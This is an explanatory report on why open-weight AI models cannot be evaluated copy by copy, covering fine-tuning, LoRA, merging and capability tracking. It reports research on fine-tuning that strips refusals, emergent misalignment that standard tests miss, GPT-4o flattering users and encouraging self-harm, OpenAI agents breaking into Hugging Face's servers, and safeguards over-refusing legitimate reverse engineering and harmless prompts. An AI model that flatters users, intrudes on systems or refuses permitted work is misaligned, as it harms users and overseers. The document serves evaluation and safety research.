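# Why every copy of an open-weight AI model cannot be evaluated, and how capability is tracked instead

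## What is an open-weight model, and what would it mean to evaluate every copy?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts until the network turns its inputs into useful outputs. A large language model has billions of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as open-weight models. Anthropic's Claude is a closed model, which means customers can use it but can't download its weights.

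"Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source". The weights are enough to run or alter a model, but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, also asks for the training code and an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the data recipe. An outside evaluator can therefore measure what such a model does but usually cannot look up what it was trained on.

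Advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best proprietary ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

### Hosted models and downloaded models

With a hosted model, the weights stay on the developer's servers. A user types a prompt into an app, or a program sends one through an API (application programming interface, a way for one program to make requests of another), and the servers send back an answer. Because every request passes through these servers, the developer can filter and log requests, close accounts, or quickly replace the model.

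Users of an open-weight model download its weights as a file. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, a newsletter explainer, estimates that the file for a model the size of Llama 4 takes up several hundred gigabytes; smaller models fit on a laptop. Running a trained model is called inference. The software loads the weights into memory, splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), and uses the weights to compute a probability for every token that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Inference doesn't require the developer's permission or an internet connection.

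Closed models can have modified versions too, because some developers let customers train a hosted model further through an API. But those versions sit on the developer's own servers, where the developer can count, test and delete them.

### Versions, copies, derivatives and set-ups

"Every copy" is ambiguous, and much of the difficulty of evaluating every copy depends on how one reads the phrase. A *version* is one distinct set of weights. A *copy* is any stored or running instance of a version, so one version can have millions of copies. A *derivative* is a version made from another version's weights. The *set-up* is everything around the weights that affects behaviour: the inference software, the prompt format, the settings that control how the software picks each token, any tools the model can use, and the computing budget for each answer.

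People make derivatives in a few common ways. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on new data, which changes its weights. A variant that needs less computation leaves the original file unchanged and trains an adapter, a small file of extra weights that the software loads alongside it. Merging combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic, in the simplest case by averaging the corresponding weights. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory.

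A hypothetical model with 8 billion parameters has a file of about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight. At 4 bits per weight, the file shrinks to about 4 gigabytes, plus a little overhead, and each stored weight can take only 16 different values instead of 65,536. Soon after release, the following might exist:

| What exists | How it came about | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| The original file | The developer trained and released it | A version |
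| A fine-tune | A clinic trained the original further on medical notes | A new version, derived from the original |
| A merge | A hobbyist averaged the clinic's weights with those of a fine-tune for programming | A new version, derived from two others |
| A 4-bit file | A volunteer quantized the original | A new version, derived from the original |
| The 4-bit file on two laptops | Two people downloaded it | Two copies of one version |

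Suppose the first laptop runs the 4-bit file in a plain chat program, while the second runs it inside software that can search the web. The weights are identical, yet the two machines may differ a good deal in what they can do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes an example. Researchers had built a language model that lacked knowledge of biological threats. With its weights unchanged, the model could still answer questions about those threats when the researchers put a textbook or scientific paper containing the answers into its prompt.

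### What an evaluation measures

To evaluate a model, an evaluator chooses a set of tasks, runs the model on them in a particular set-up, and scores the answers. If the 8-billion-parameter original solves 120 of 200 programming problems, its score is 60 per cent. The score applies to that combination of weights, set-up and tasks. It also depends on elicitation, the evaluator's effort to bring out the model's full ability, for instance by trying several prompts or allowing more attempts.

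Scores also vary by chance. With 200 independent problems, a score of 60 per cent has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a second run on fresh problems of the same kind could easily give 57 or 63. This variation reflects the limited precision of one measurement and does not mean that two copies of the file differ.

Evaluators measure at least three properties of a model, which need to be kept separate here. *Capability* is what a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to perform. *Tendency* is what it usually does when the prompt leaves the matter open, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. *Refusal* is whether it declines a request it could fulfil. A model that refuses to write a fraudulent email may still be able to write one, and a test that records only the refusal will not show this.

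Modification affects the three differently, and refusal is the most fragile. Casper and colleagues report that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone state-of-the-art safety training within dozens of training steps, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it, and standard evaluations often missed the change.

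Capability seems to be harder to remove, and harder to restore once it is truly absent. The evidence comes from experiments in which developers filter the data before training a model. Casper and colleagues interpret these experiments as showing that leaving out the text of an entire scientific or engineering field can give a lasting safeguard, but that filtering aimed at simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests, does not. They note that results vary with the details of the filtering, and that one attempt on OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. After release, a small amount of fine-tuning, or more reasoning steps per answer, can raise a model's capability well above its advertised level.

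Evaluators can infer very little about a model's derivatives from finding that the original refuses dangerous requests. They can infer more from finding that the original *cannot* do something, though how much more is an open question.

### The argument in four premises

People often state as a plain fact that nobody can evaluate every copy of an open-weight model. It is better to treat the claim as the conclusion of an argument, whose premises one can test separately:

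1. A result for one version in one set-up does not reliably hold for other versions or other set-ups.
2. There are too many versions to test one by one.
3. Many versions are out of evaluators' sight.
4. Nobody can recall a release.

One test can cover any number of copies of a model, provided the files are identical and run in the same set-up. A checksum, a short code that a program computes from a file's contents, can confirm that the files match. Casper and colleagues give more than 3 million monthly downloads for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two models that OpenAI released openly in August 2025. If everyone who downloaded it ran it unaltered and in the same way, a single good evaluation would cover all those copies. Evaluating every copy is difficult because people can alter the model and run it in different ways, and evaluators cannot see everything they do with it.

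The argument depends mostly on the first premise. If it were false, a careful test of the original would be enough for every derivative, however many there were and wherever people kept them. The premise requires only that results sometimes fail to carry over from the original to a derivative, and that nobody can say in advance when. It may hold for one kind of modification and not another, or for refusal and not capability, so fine-tuning, merging, quantization and local set-ups each need separate treatment.

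The second premise is about cost. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, hosted more than two million of them in 2025. It also describes a growing layer of intermediaries who quantize, fine-tune and repackage the big developers' models. Money, automation and good sampling could reduce, if not remove, the problem of testing so many versions. Casper and colleagues treat evaluating thousands of models as an unsolved technical problem, not an impossible one.

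The third premise is harder to get around, because an evaluator cannot test a file it has never seen, whatever its budget. A derivative on Hugging Face is at least public, but the clinic's fine-tune may never leave the clinic. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, conclude that before release, developers should reason about a distribution of possible variants instead of a single deployed system. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety group, produced the framework with Z.AI, a developer that itself releases open-weight models. Supporters of open weights also accept the premise. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with more than 270 signatories by August 2026, opposes prohibition but concedes that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". Because developers and supporters of open-weight models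 have the most to lose from the premise, their acceptance of it gives less reason to suspect that it is a talking point.

### Why a release cannot be undone

The fourth premise does not make testing any harder. It determines what a result is worth when it arrives late.

Casper and colleagues compare two of OpenAI's releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluation then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version for every user, which it could do because the model ran on its own servers. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, because publishing a corrected file would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

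Hugging Face or GitHub can take a model down, and a licence can forbid certain uses, but these are partial remedies because existing copies keep working. Bengio and colleagues think that takedowns are a significant obstacle to casual misuse, though a determined person can still find a copy that someone has stored or uploaded elsewhere. Licence terms are weaker. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users worked with Meta's models although the licence forbade it.

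Tse and colleagues observe that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. An evaluation can therefore change the release decision only if it is done beforehand. Later evaluations can only provide information about a model that is already available, though this can still be useful for warning users or preparing defences.

### What open weights offer in return

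The freedom to download and alter a model also brings considerable benefits. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, so open weights let people with far less money build on models they could not have paid to train. They can adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and they can run it on their own machines, which keeps sensitive data away from outside companies.

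The most relevant effect of open weights here is that they allow outside scrutiny. Some safety research requires direct access to a model's parameters and internal activity, which an ordinary API does not provide. With the weights, researchers can independently check a developer's claims and repeat each other's experiments on a file that does not change. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. Bengio and colleagues caution that a larger pool of testers makes it more likely that someone finds a flaw, but does not guarantee it.

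Open-weight models sometimes help defenders too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate. The safeguards on closed Claude models had misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

People disagree about whether openness helps defenders more than attackers overall. Microsoft and its co-signatories believe it does. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His main worry is biology, where he fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while a defence would take years. Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and many of the letter's signatories sell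 computing or services for open ones. Amodei wants safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, rather than a ban, and he wants rigorous tests before release to settle questions like the one about biology. But for an open-weight model, such a test starts from the one version the developer has, and its value after release depends on how far the result holds for the versions other people make.

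## Does a test of the original model still hold after fine-tuning?

A test of the original model gives a reasonable upper estimate of general ability for most of its fine-tunes, though a minority exceed it, sometimes by a wide margin. The same test is a poor guide to refusals and other safety behaviour. Fine-tuning on entirely harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and nobody can yet reliably predict when this will happen.

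### How fine-tuning changes the weights

In ordinary (supervised) fine-tuning, a developer collects prompts and the answers the model should give. The training software computes the probability the model assigns to each token of a desired answer, then moves every weight slightly up or down, whichever would raise that probability. Over many repetitions, the model's answers come to resemble the examples.

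Fine-tuning calculates changes to the model from the training examples alone. If a change that helps the clinic's model write medical notes also makes it less likely to refuse a dangerous request, fine-tuning won't correct this unless the clinic's data includes some refusals.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so each new version takes up as much storage as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adaptation, a cheaper method that has since become a popular way to make adapters. Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, x, and a matrix W turns one such list into another by multiplication, giving Wx. LoRA leaves W as it is, trains two much thinner matrices, B and A, and adds their product to W:

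W' = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Training therefore sets 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 values, less than 1 per cent of the number in W. B starts out as all zeros, so the adapted model is identical to the original until training begins.

For GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted models would then take about 354 gigabytes in total instead of 35 terabytes. A developer can also add BA to W permanently, which produces an ordinary weights file of the same size and shape as the original.

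### Why a small update can have wide effects

An adapter with under 1 per cent as many values as the model can still alter all 16.8 million entries of W, because the product BA, which is added to W, also has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns.

The simplest case is rank 1, where A is a single row of numbers and B a single column. Multiplying A by the input x gives one number, which is large when x closely matches the pattern in A. The model then adds that multiple of B to its output. Every input that contains the pattern therefore has its output shifted along B, whatever its subject. If the pattern occurred in all the requests a model normally refuses, an adapter trained for some other purpose could affect its answers to all of them. Real patterns rarely match one category of requests this neatly, but the example shows why a small file can have broad effects.

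Even at rank 1, LoRA trains about 3 million values in an 8-billion-parameter model. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) introduced a variant that can train as few as one. They applied it to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and training reinforces the ones that reach the right answer. Training 13 values, or 26 bytes, raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76 to 91 per cent.

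Supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 values reached only 83 per cent. Morris and colleagues suggest this is because a worked solution contains many incidental details, all of which supervised training tries to reproduce, while a right-or-wrong mark carries very little information, all of it relevant.

The size of the gain depends on the baseline. In a second comparison, Morris and colleagues used the untrained model's scores from earlier work. Its GSM8K score there was already 88.2 per cent, and the 13-value version reached 91.8. Harder tests left more room to improve, and the average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 50.1, about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion weights. They note that the Qwen models' original training data may have included similar problems, which would make these models unusually easy to improve.

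An update of thirteen numbers is too small to hold much mathematics. Most of the skill must already have been in the model, and the update made the model use it more readily. The size of the change to the weights is therefore a poor way for an evaluator to decide which fine-tunes need a new test.

### How a thousand examples raised a model's mathematics scores

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, used ordinary supervised fine-tuning with very little data. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had a Google Gemini model write out its reasoning and answer for each. They discarded badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen models could solve. They chose 1,000 of the remaining questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long reasoning.

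They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, training cost about $21, not counting data preparation.

| Test | Original | After fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, with extra reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 competition problems) | 26.7% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| MATH500 (500 competition problems) | 84.0% | 92.6% | 93.0% |
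| GPQA Diamond (198 advanced science questions) | 49.0% | 56.6% | 59.6% |

In the last column, the set-up changed, with no further change to the weights. When the model was about to stop reasoning, the software added the word "Wait" and made it continue.

The AIME result is imprecise because the test has only 30 problems. The fine-tuned model solved 15 of them and the original solved 8, a difference of a little under two standard errors. The MATH500 result is firmer, since correct answers rose from 420 to 463, an increase of more than four standard errors. The improvement is almost certainly real, but its size on the hardest problems is uncertain.

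The original model may already have had the ability, and a better test might have found it. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the model learned to reason during its original training and that their examples merely activated the skill. But when they tried a common elicitation method, letting the original model answer each question up to 64 times and taking the most frequent answer, it still did worse than the fine-tuned version. An evaluator who relied on this method would have underestimated what a user could get from the model for a few dollars.

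The examples also came from a stronger, closed model. Evaluators can fine-tune an open-weight model before testing it, but only on data that exists at the time, and they cannot know what training examples next year's models will provide.

*s1* may overstate the risk for newer models. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, and developers now put much more effort into a model's reasoning before releasing it, so the same thousand examples would probably add less to a current model.

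### How far public fine-tunes drift in ability

Most people who fine-tune a model have less expertise than the *s1* team or a goal other than raising a score. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (2026) gives a better idea of what most people's fine-tuning produces. In it, Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen tested more than 2,000 public models in four families, each family descended from one open-weight model. They used 2,500 randomly chosen questions on science, general knowledge, common sense, programming and school mathematics.

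| Family | Best official version, overall | Random pick, average overall | Best fine-tune, overall | Mathematics, official version and best fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71.6% | 58.8% | 73.2% | 83.5% and 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.3% | 59.9% | 79.1% | 89.7% and 92.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 55.6% | 43.1% | 69.6% | 40.6% and 80.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.3% | 60.1% | 74.7% | 83.2% and 96.0% |

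On average, a model picked at random scored 11 to 18 percentage points below the best official version. According to Kahana and colleagues, the vast majority of uploads are low quality or broken. But roughly 30 to 60 models in each family did better than the best official version. That is an estimated 5 to 21 per cent of each family, taking the family's size to be about twice the average rank of a random pick.

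This is good evidence that test results for the original model carry over to its fine-tunes, at least as a rough upper limit. Four in five models in the Mistral family, and more than nine in ten in the Llama family, scored no higher overall than the best official version. In the two Qwen families, the best of several hundred fine-tunes improved the overall score by less than two points. Part of that gain may be luck, because the highest of several hundred noisy scores tends to be an overestimate.

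The ceiling is much less reliable for a single subject. One Mistral fine-tune roughly doubled the official version's mathematics score, and one Llama fine-tune cut the error rate from 16.8 to 4 per cent. Some gains of this kind could come from training on the test questions, deliberately or not. But *s1* checked its training data for overlap with the test questions and still found a large improvement, so such overlap is unlikely to explain every case.

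The original model's score gives an evaluator a rough idea of the room for improvement, but the evaluator can't use it to predict how much a fine-tune will actually gain. Qwen2.5-7B, which started with the highest mathematics score, gained only 2.4 points. But Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B started with almost the same score, and the best Llama fine-tune gained more than twice as much as the best Qwen2.5-3B one.

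The average fine-tune is also the wrong measure of misuse risk, because someone who wants a dangerous capability can choose the best available version, even if hundreds of others are broken. These tests covered ordinary school and professional subjects, so they can't show how often a fine-tune exceeds its original at dangerous tasks.

### How harmless data can weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how much fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. They fine-tuned two models with extensive safety training, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on popular harmless datasets, including Alpaca and Dolly, which are general collections of instructions with helpful answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, covering 11 kinds of use that the developers' policies prohibited,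 and had GPT-4 grade each answer for harmfulness.

After one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, the share of Llama's answers with the worst grade rose from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent, or from 1 answer to 53. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent. Dolly had a somewhat smaller effect, raising the share from 0.6 to 12.1 per cent for Llama and from 4.5 to 23.9 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qi and colleagues used the same system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) before and after fine-tuning, so a change of prompt can't explain the difference.

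The loss was uneven. Both models became consistently more willing to help with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other prohibited uses, a difference that an average refusal score would hide. Larger adjustments at each training step generally made the damage worse. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model may forget its safety training as it learns something new, or that training it to be more helpful may work against its training to avoid harm.

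Both models are now old, but researchers still treat the problem as current. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) uses ordinary fine-tuning on three harmless tasks as its baseline: judging the sentiment of film reviews, solving school mathematics problems and sorting news stories by topic. It describes this baseline as degrading safety. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for detecting and repairing losses of safety, includes a set of adapters that refuse less often than the models they started from. It is intended for the developer who did the fine-tuning, who is in the best position to check for a loss. This leaves out hobbyists who never think to check and developers who don't mind the result.

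Fine-tuning can also make a model safer. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) took models without safety training, including Meta's first LLaMA, and fine-tuned each on 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca. They then repeated the training with between 100 and 2,000 safety examples added, most of them refusals of harmful requests. Without the safety examples, 44 of the first 50 answers they inspected by hand were unsafe. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples made the answers substantially less harmful.

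Adding 2,000 safety examples during fine-tuning hardly changed the general ability of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. It scored 77.09 per cent on BoolQ, a reading comprehension test, compared with 77.16 without them, and its scores on two other benchmarks also stayed within half a point. But the model responded over-cautiously to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as questions about killing weeds, a side effect the benchmarks did not reveal.

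Bianchi and colleagues therefore provide evidence that some test results carry over to a fine-tuned model and others don't. The original's ability scores predicted the fine-tune's almost exactly, but its results on harmful requests were badly misleading, this time because the fine-tune handled such requests much better than those results suggested.

Flaws may be more likely than good behaviour to carry over to a derivative, because it keeps any trait that nobody changes. Tse and colleagues warn that biases and vulnerabilities in a base model spread to the many applications built on it. An evaluator who finds a bias in the original has good reason to check the derivatives for it.

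There is much less evidence about the safety of publicly shared fine-tunes than about their ability. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) measures the loss of safety in public models from Hugging Face, but its main sample has only nine models based on Llama-3.2-1B and five based on Qwen3-1.7B. The researchers favoured well-documented models and deliberately included some that their makers had intended to be unsafe, so the sample can show that some public fine-tunes lose safety, but not what proportion do.

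### When narrow training has broad effects

Losing some refusals is an understandable side effect of training a model to be helpful, but other effects of fine-tuning are harder to anticipate. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write code with security flaws sometimes gave harmful or hostile answers to open-ended questions unrelated to programming, even though the training examples contained no such answers. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intended.

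The rate varied widely between models. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), which builds on this research, puts it at roughly 20 per cent of responses for GPT-4o and about 50 per cent for the more recent GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, after fine-tuning it with a rank-32 adapter.

The finding has held up in later work. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeats the experiment on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two much larger Qwen models. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on matching secure code, using the same training recipe, to separate the effect of the security flaws from that of training on code in general. They asked each version eight open-ended questions 30 times each and had GPT-4o score the answers. Alignment fell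 after training on insecure code in all four models.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared each model's internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning. The activity had shifted in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated evaluation questions, roughly as one would expect if fine-tuning changed patterns of activity that many inputs share. The resulting misalignment was broad, but it affected some questions much more than others.

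Few people set out to train a model on bad code, but a large dataset may contain some by accident. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* cites an experiment that mixed correct and incorrect examples in GPT-4o's training data. About 75 per cent of the code had to be incorrect before emergent misalignment appeared, which suggests that a few flawed programs are unlikely to cause it. For health advice, however, it appeared when only about 25 per cent of the examples were incorrect.

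A lower rate of misaligned answers on a standard test may also be misleading. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary, well-behaved conversations. Fine-tuned versions of DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, appeared aligned in the standard evaluation, whatever the proportion of insecure code. When a system prompt placed them in a coding context, those trained on a higher proportion of insecure code gave misaligned answers more often. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed a similar pattern.

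This makes repeating the original tests on each fine-tune a less reliable remedy. These versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 would have passed the repeated tests. To find the problem, an evaluator would have needed to know, or guess, that the training data involved code.

Some methods reduce the effect during training. One, concept-ablation fine-tuning, blocks selected patterns of internal activity while the model learns. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* reports that this method cut emergent misalignment about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. But it protects only the fine-tuned models whose makers choose to use it.

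### Do the training data predict the result?

A fine-tune's training data help evaluators predict its behaviour. Reasoning examples tend to improve reasoning, examples of refusals tend to make a model refuse, and a dataset full of bad medical advice is an obvious warning sign. If evaluators could predict behaviour reliably from the data, they could test only the risky fine-tunes.

Fine-tuning on harmless-looking data can damage a model's safety training, and a person screening the dataset for dangerous content would let that data through. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites research which found that, among harmless examples, those with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to do the most damage.

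Even for capability, the subject of the training data does not fully predict how a model will score. When Muennighoff and colleagues replaced their thousand chosen examples with a random thousand from the same pool, the model solved 11 of the 30 AIME mathematics problems instead of 15. Its MATH500 score changed less, from 93.0 to 90.6 per cent. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 chip-hours and gave results only slightly better than the chosen thousand.

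The same data can also produce different results in different models or with different training methods. Fine-tuning on insecure code had a much larger effect on GPT-4.1 than on GPT-4o. When only 13 parameters were trained, reinforcement learning improved mathematics performance far more than supervised training did. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* compares adapters with full fine-tuning on the same insecure-code data in the Qwen2.5-32B family and concludes that emergent misalignment depends on the training method.

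Zhang and colleagues recorded the original model's internal activity as it processed the evaluation questions, before any narrow fine-tuning, and could use this to predict which questions would later draw misaligned answers. This suggests that better tests of the original could show where its derivatives are likely to fail. The method is not yet practical for forecasting, because the predictions concern one type of narrow fine-tuning and an evaluator would first have to know that someone had carried it out.

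Evaluators often will not know whether the original test still holds. Kahana and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of the unpopular models that beat the popular ones had no documentation of the relevant strength. *Safety Direction Adapter* describes organisations that must decide whether to deploy, block or repair a fine-tune with only an incomplete account of its training from the supplier. Because they have the model file, they can still test it themselves. Given the results for DeepSeek-V3.1, they should use both the standard questions and prompts from the field in which the model was probably trained.

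## Does a merged model inherit its parents' test results?

A merged model combines the weights of other models, called its parents, and can score far above or far below them. Merges of randomly chosen fine-tunes mostly score close to the base model that the fine-tunes share. But people who merge models usually choose the parents and settings for a purpose and keep the best result, so the parents' scores give only a first guess at what a merge can do.

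Merging needs no training, so hobbyists can afford to do it. Large developers also use it. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) lists Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2 among the models built using merging.

### How merging works

Most methods start with a base model and several of its fine-tunes. The software subtracts the base's weights from each fine-tune's weights, which leaves only the changes that fine-tuning made. It multiplies each set of changes by a chosen number, λ, and adds the results to the base:

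merged weights = base + Σ λᵢ(θᵢ − base)

Here θᵢ stands for the weights of the i-th fine-tune. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) attributes this method, called task arithmetic, to a 2023 paper by Ilharco and colleagues.

Suppose a hobbyist merges a clinic's medical fine-tune with one for programming, and each model has only three weights:

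| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| Medical fine-tune | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| Programming fine-tune | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Medical changes | +0.20 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Programming changes | +0.10 | +0.30 | +0.20 |
| Merge with both λ = 0.5 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.75 |
| Merge with both λ = 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| TIES merge | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

With both λs at 0.5, the merge is the plain average of the two parents. With both at 1, the first weight rises to 0.80, higher than in either parent, because both fine-tunes had raised it and the merge adds the two increases. A merge therefore doesn't have to lie between its parents. The fine-tunes moved the third weight in opposite directions, so most of the medical change cancels out, and any medical skill that depended on that change may weaken.

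TIES, a method that Yadav and colleagues published in 2023, is designed to limit such conflicts. It first discards each fine-tune's smallest changes. In the example, it keeps the two largest from each, so it drops the programming model's +0.10. For each weight, it then finds the direction with the larger total change and averages only the changes in that direction. At the third weight, the medical model's −0.30 is larger than the programming model's +0.20, so TIES keeps the full −0.30 and drops the +0.20. Another method, DARE, discards changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it drops 90 per cent of them, it multiplies the remainder by ten. People often combine the two methods as DARE-TIES.

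Combining models' weights makes sense only if weights at the same position do the same job in each model. When developers train two networks from scratch, similar functions can end up in different places, and averaging the weights would mix unrelated numbers. Models fine-tuned from the same base keep its arrangement. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.99 or more between the weights of typical merge parents, where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. The changes made by separate fine-tuning runs are nearly at right angles, so overall they neither reinforce nor oppose each other much, though they can still clash at individual weights.

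### When a merge outscores its parents

In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) merged three fine-tunes of Mistral-7B, one specialised in Japanese and two in mathematics, to make a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. They used an evolutionary algorithm to choose the settings for the merging method, DARE-TIES. Over 1,000 trials, the algorithm tested each merge on 1,069 practice problems and concentrated on variations of the settings that had worked best.

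They tested the winner on 250 other problems. An answer counted only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

| Model | Japanese mathematics | General Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese parent | 9.6% | 66.1 |
| First mathematics parent | 18.4% | 60.1 |
| Second mathematics parent | 30.0% | 56.5 |
| TIES merge, standard settings | 4.4% | 63.7 |
| DARE-TIES merge, standard settings | 35.2% | 66.3 |
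| DARE-TIES merge, evolved settings | 52.0% | 70.5 |

The best merge solved 130 problems and the best parent solved 75, a gap of about five standard errors. The marking rule partly explains why the parents did badly, since the mathematics models were good at mathematics but poor at Japanese. An evaluator who had tested each parent in its own speciality might have guessed that a merge could combine the two skills.

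Nobody could have predicted from the parents' scores how well a particular merge would do. The same three parents produced one merge with 11 correct answers, fewer than any parent, and another with 130. The general Japanese score, an average over nine tasks, would have helped little, because it differed by less than seven points across the three merges.

In the best-performing settings, the scaling factors added up to nearly 2, so the merge amplified the parents' changes instead of averaging them. Akiba and colleagues also fine-tuned each parent on the same 1,069 problems, and the best result was 43.2 per cent. An evaluator who used that fine-tuning to estimate the highest score obtainable from the parents would have underestimated it.

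Mistral-7B dates from 2023, and newer models have fewer gaps as wide as the one between its skill in mathematics and its skill in Japanese. The experiment is still a warning about any dangerous task that needs two skills. Two fine-tuned models could each fail a test of that task because each lacks one of the skills, but a model made by merging them could pass.

### What happens in an ordinary merge

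Very few merged models are tuned over a thousand trials. Hitit and colleagues tested combinations nobody had designed for a purpose. For each of four Llama and Qwen base models, they took 12 public fine-tunes and drew 15 random subsets at each of several sizes. They merged each subset by several methods and ran the merged models on 16 standard benchmarks.

With task arithmetic, merges of a moderate number of fine-tunes reliably beat both the base model and every parent, but usually by less than 1 per cent on average. TIES merges scored close to the base model, as expected, because the settings kept only the largest tenth of each fine-tune's changes and then scaled them down to a tenth of their size. The largest gain on any one benchmark was 13.07 per cent, on a test of physical reasoning, for a merge of all twelve fine-tunes of the smallest Llama.

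An evaluator can therefore make a fair guess at a random merge's general ability score from the base model's. This is less reliable for specialist skills. *EMR-Merging* (2024) reports results for eight specialist language models merged by task arithmetic. One specialist was 87 per cent accurate at judging whether one sentence followed from another. The merged model scored 59 per cent with λ at 0.3 and 36 per cent with λ at 0.1, barely better than guessing among the three possible answers.

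### Safety after merging

Merging can strengthen or weaken a model's safeguards, depending on which models are merged. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues combined the changes from a specialist fine-tune with those from a safety-trained model. The specialist became safer and stayed useful. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2024) reports that merging improved both safety and general performance across many languages, although the balance between the two varied with the merging method.

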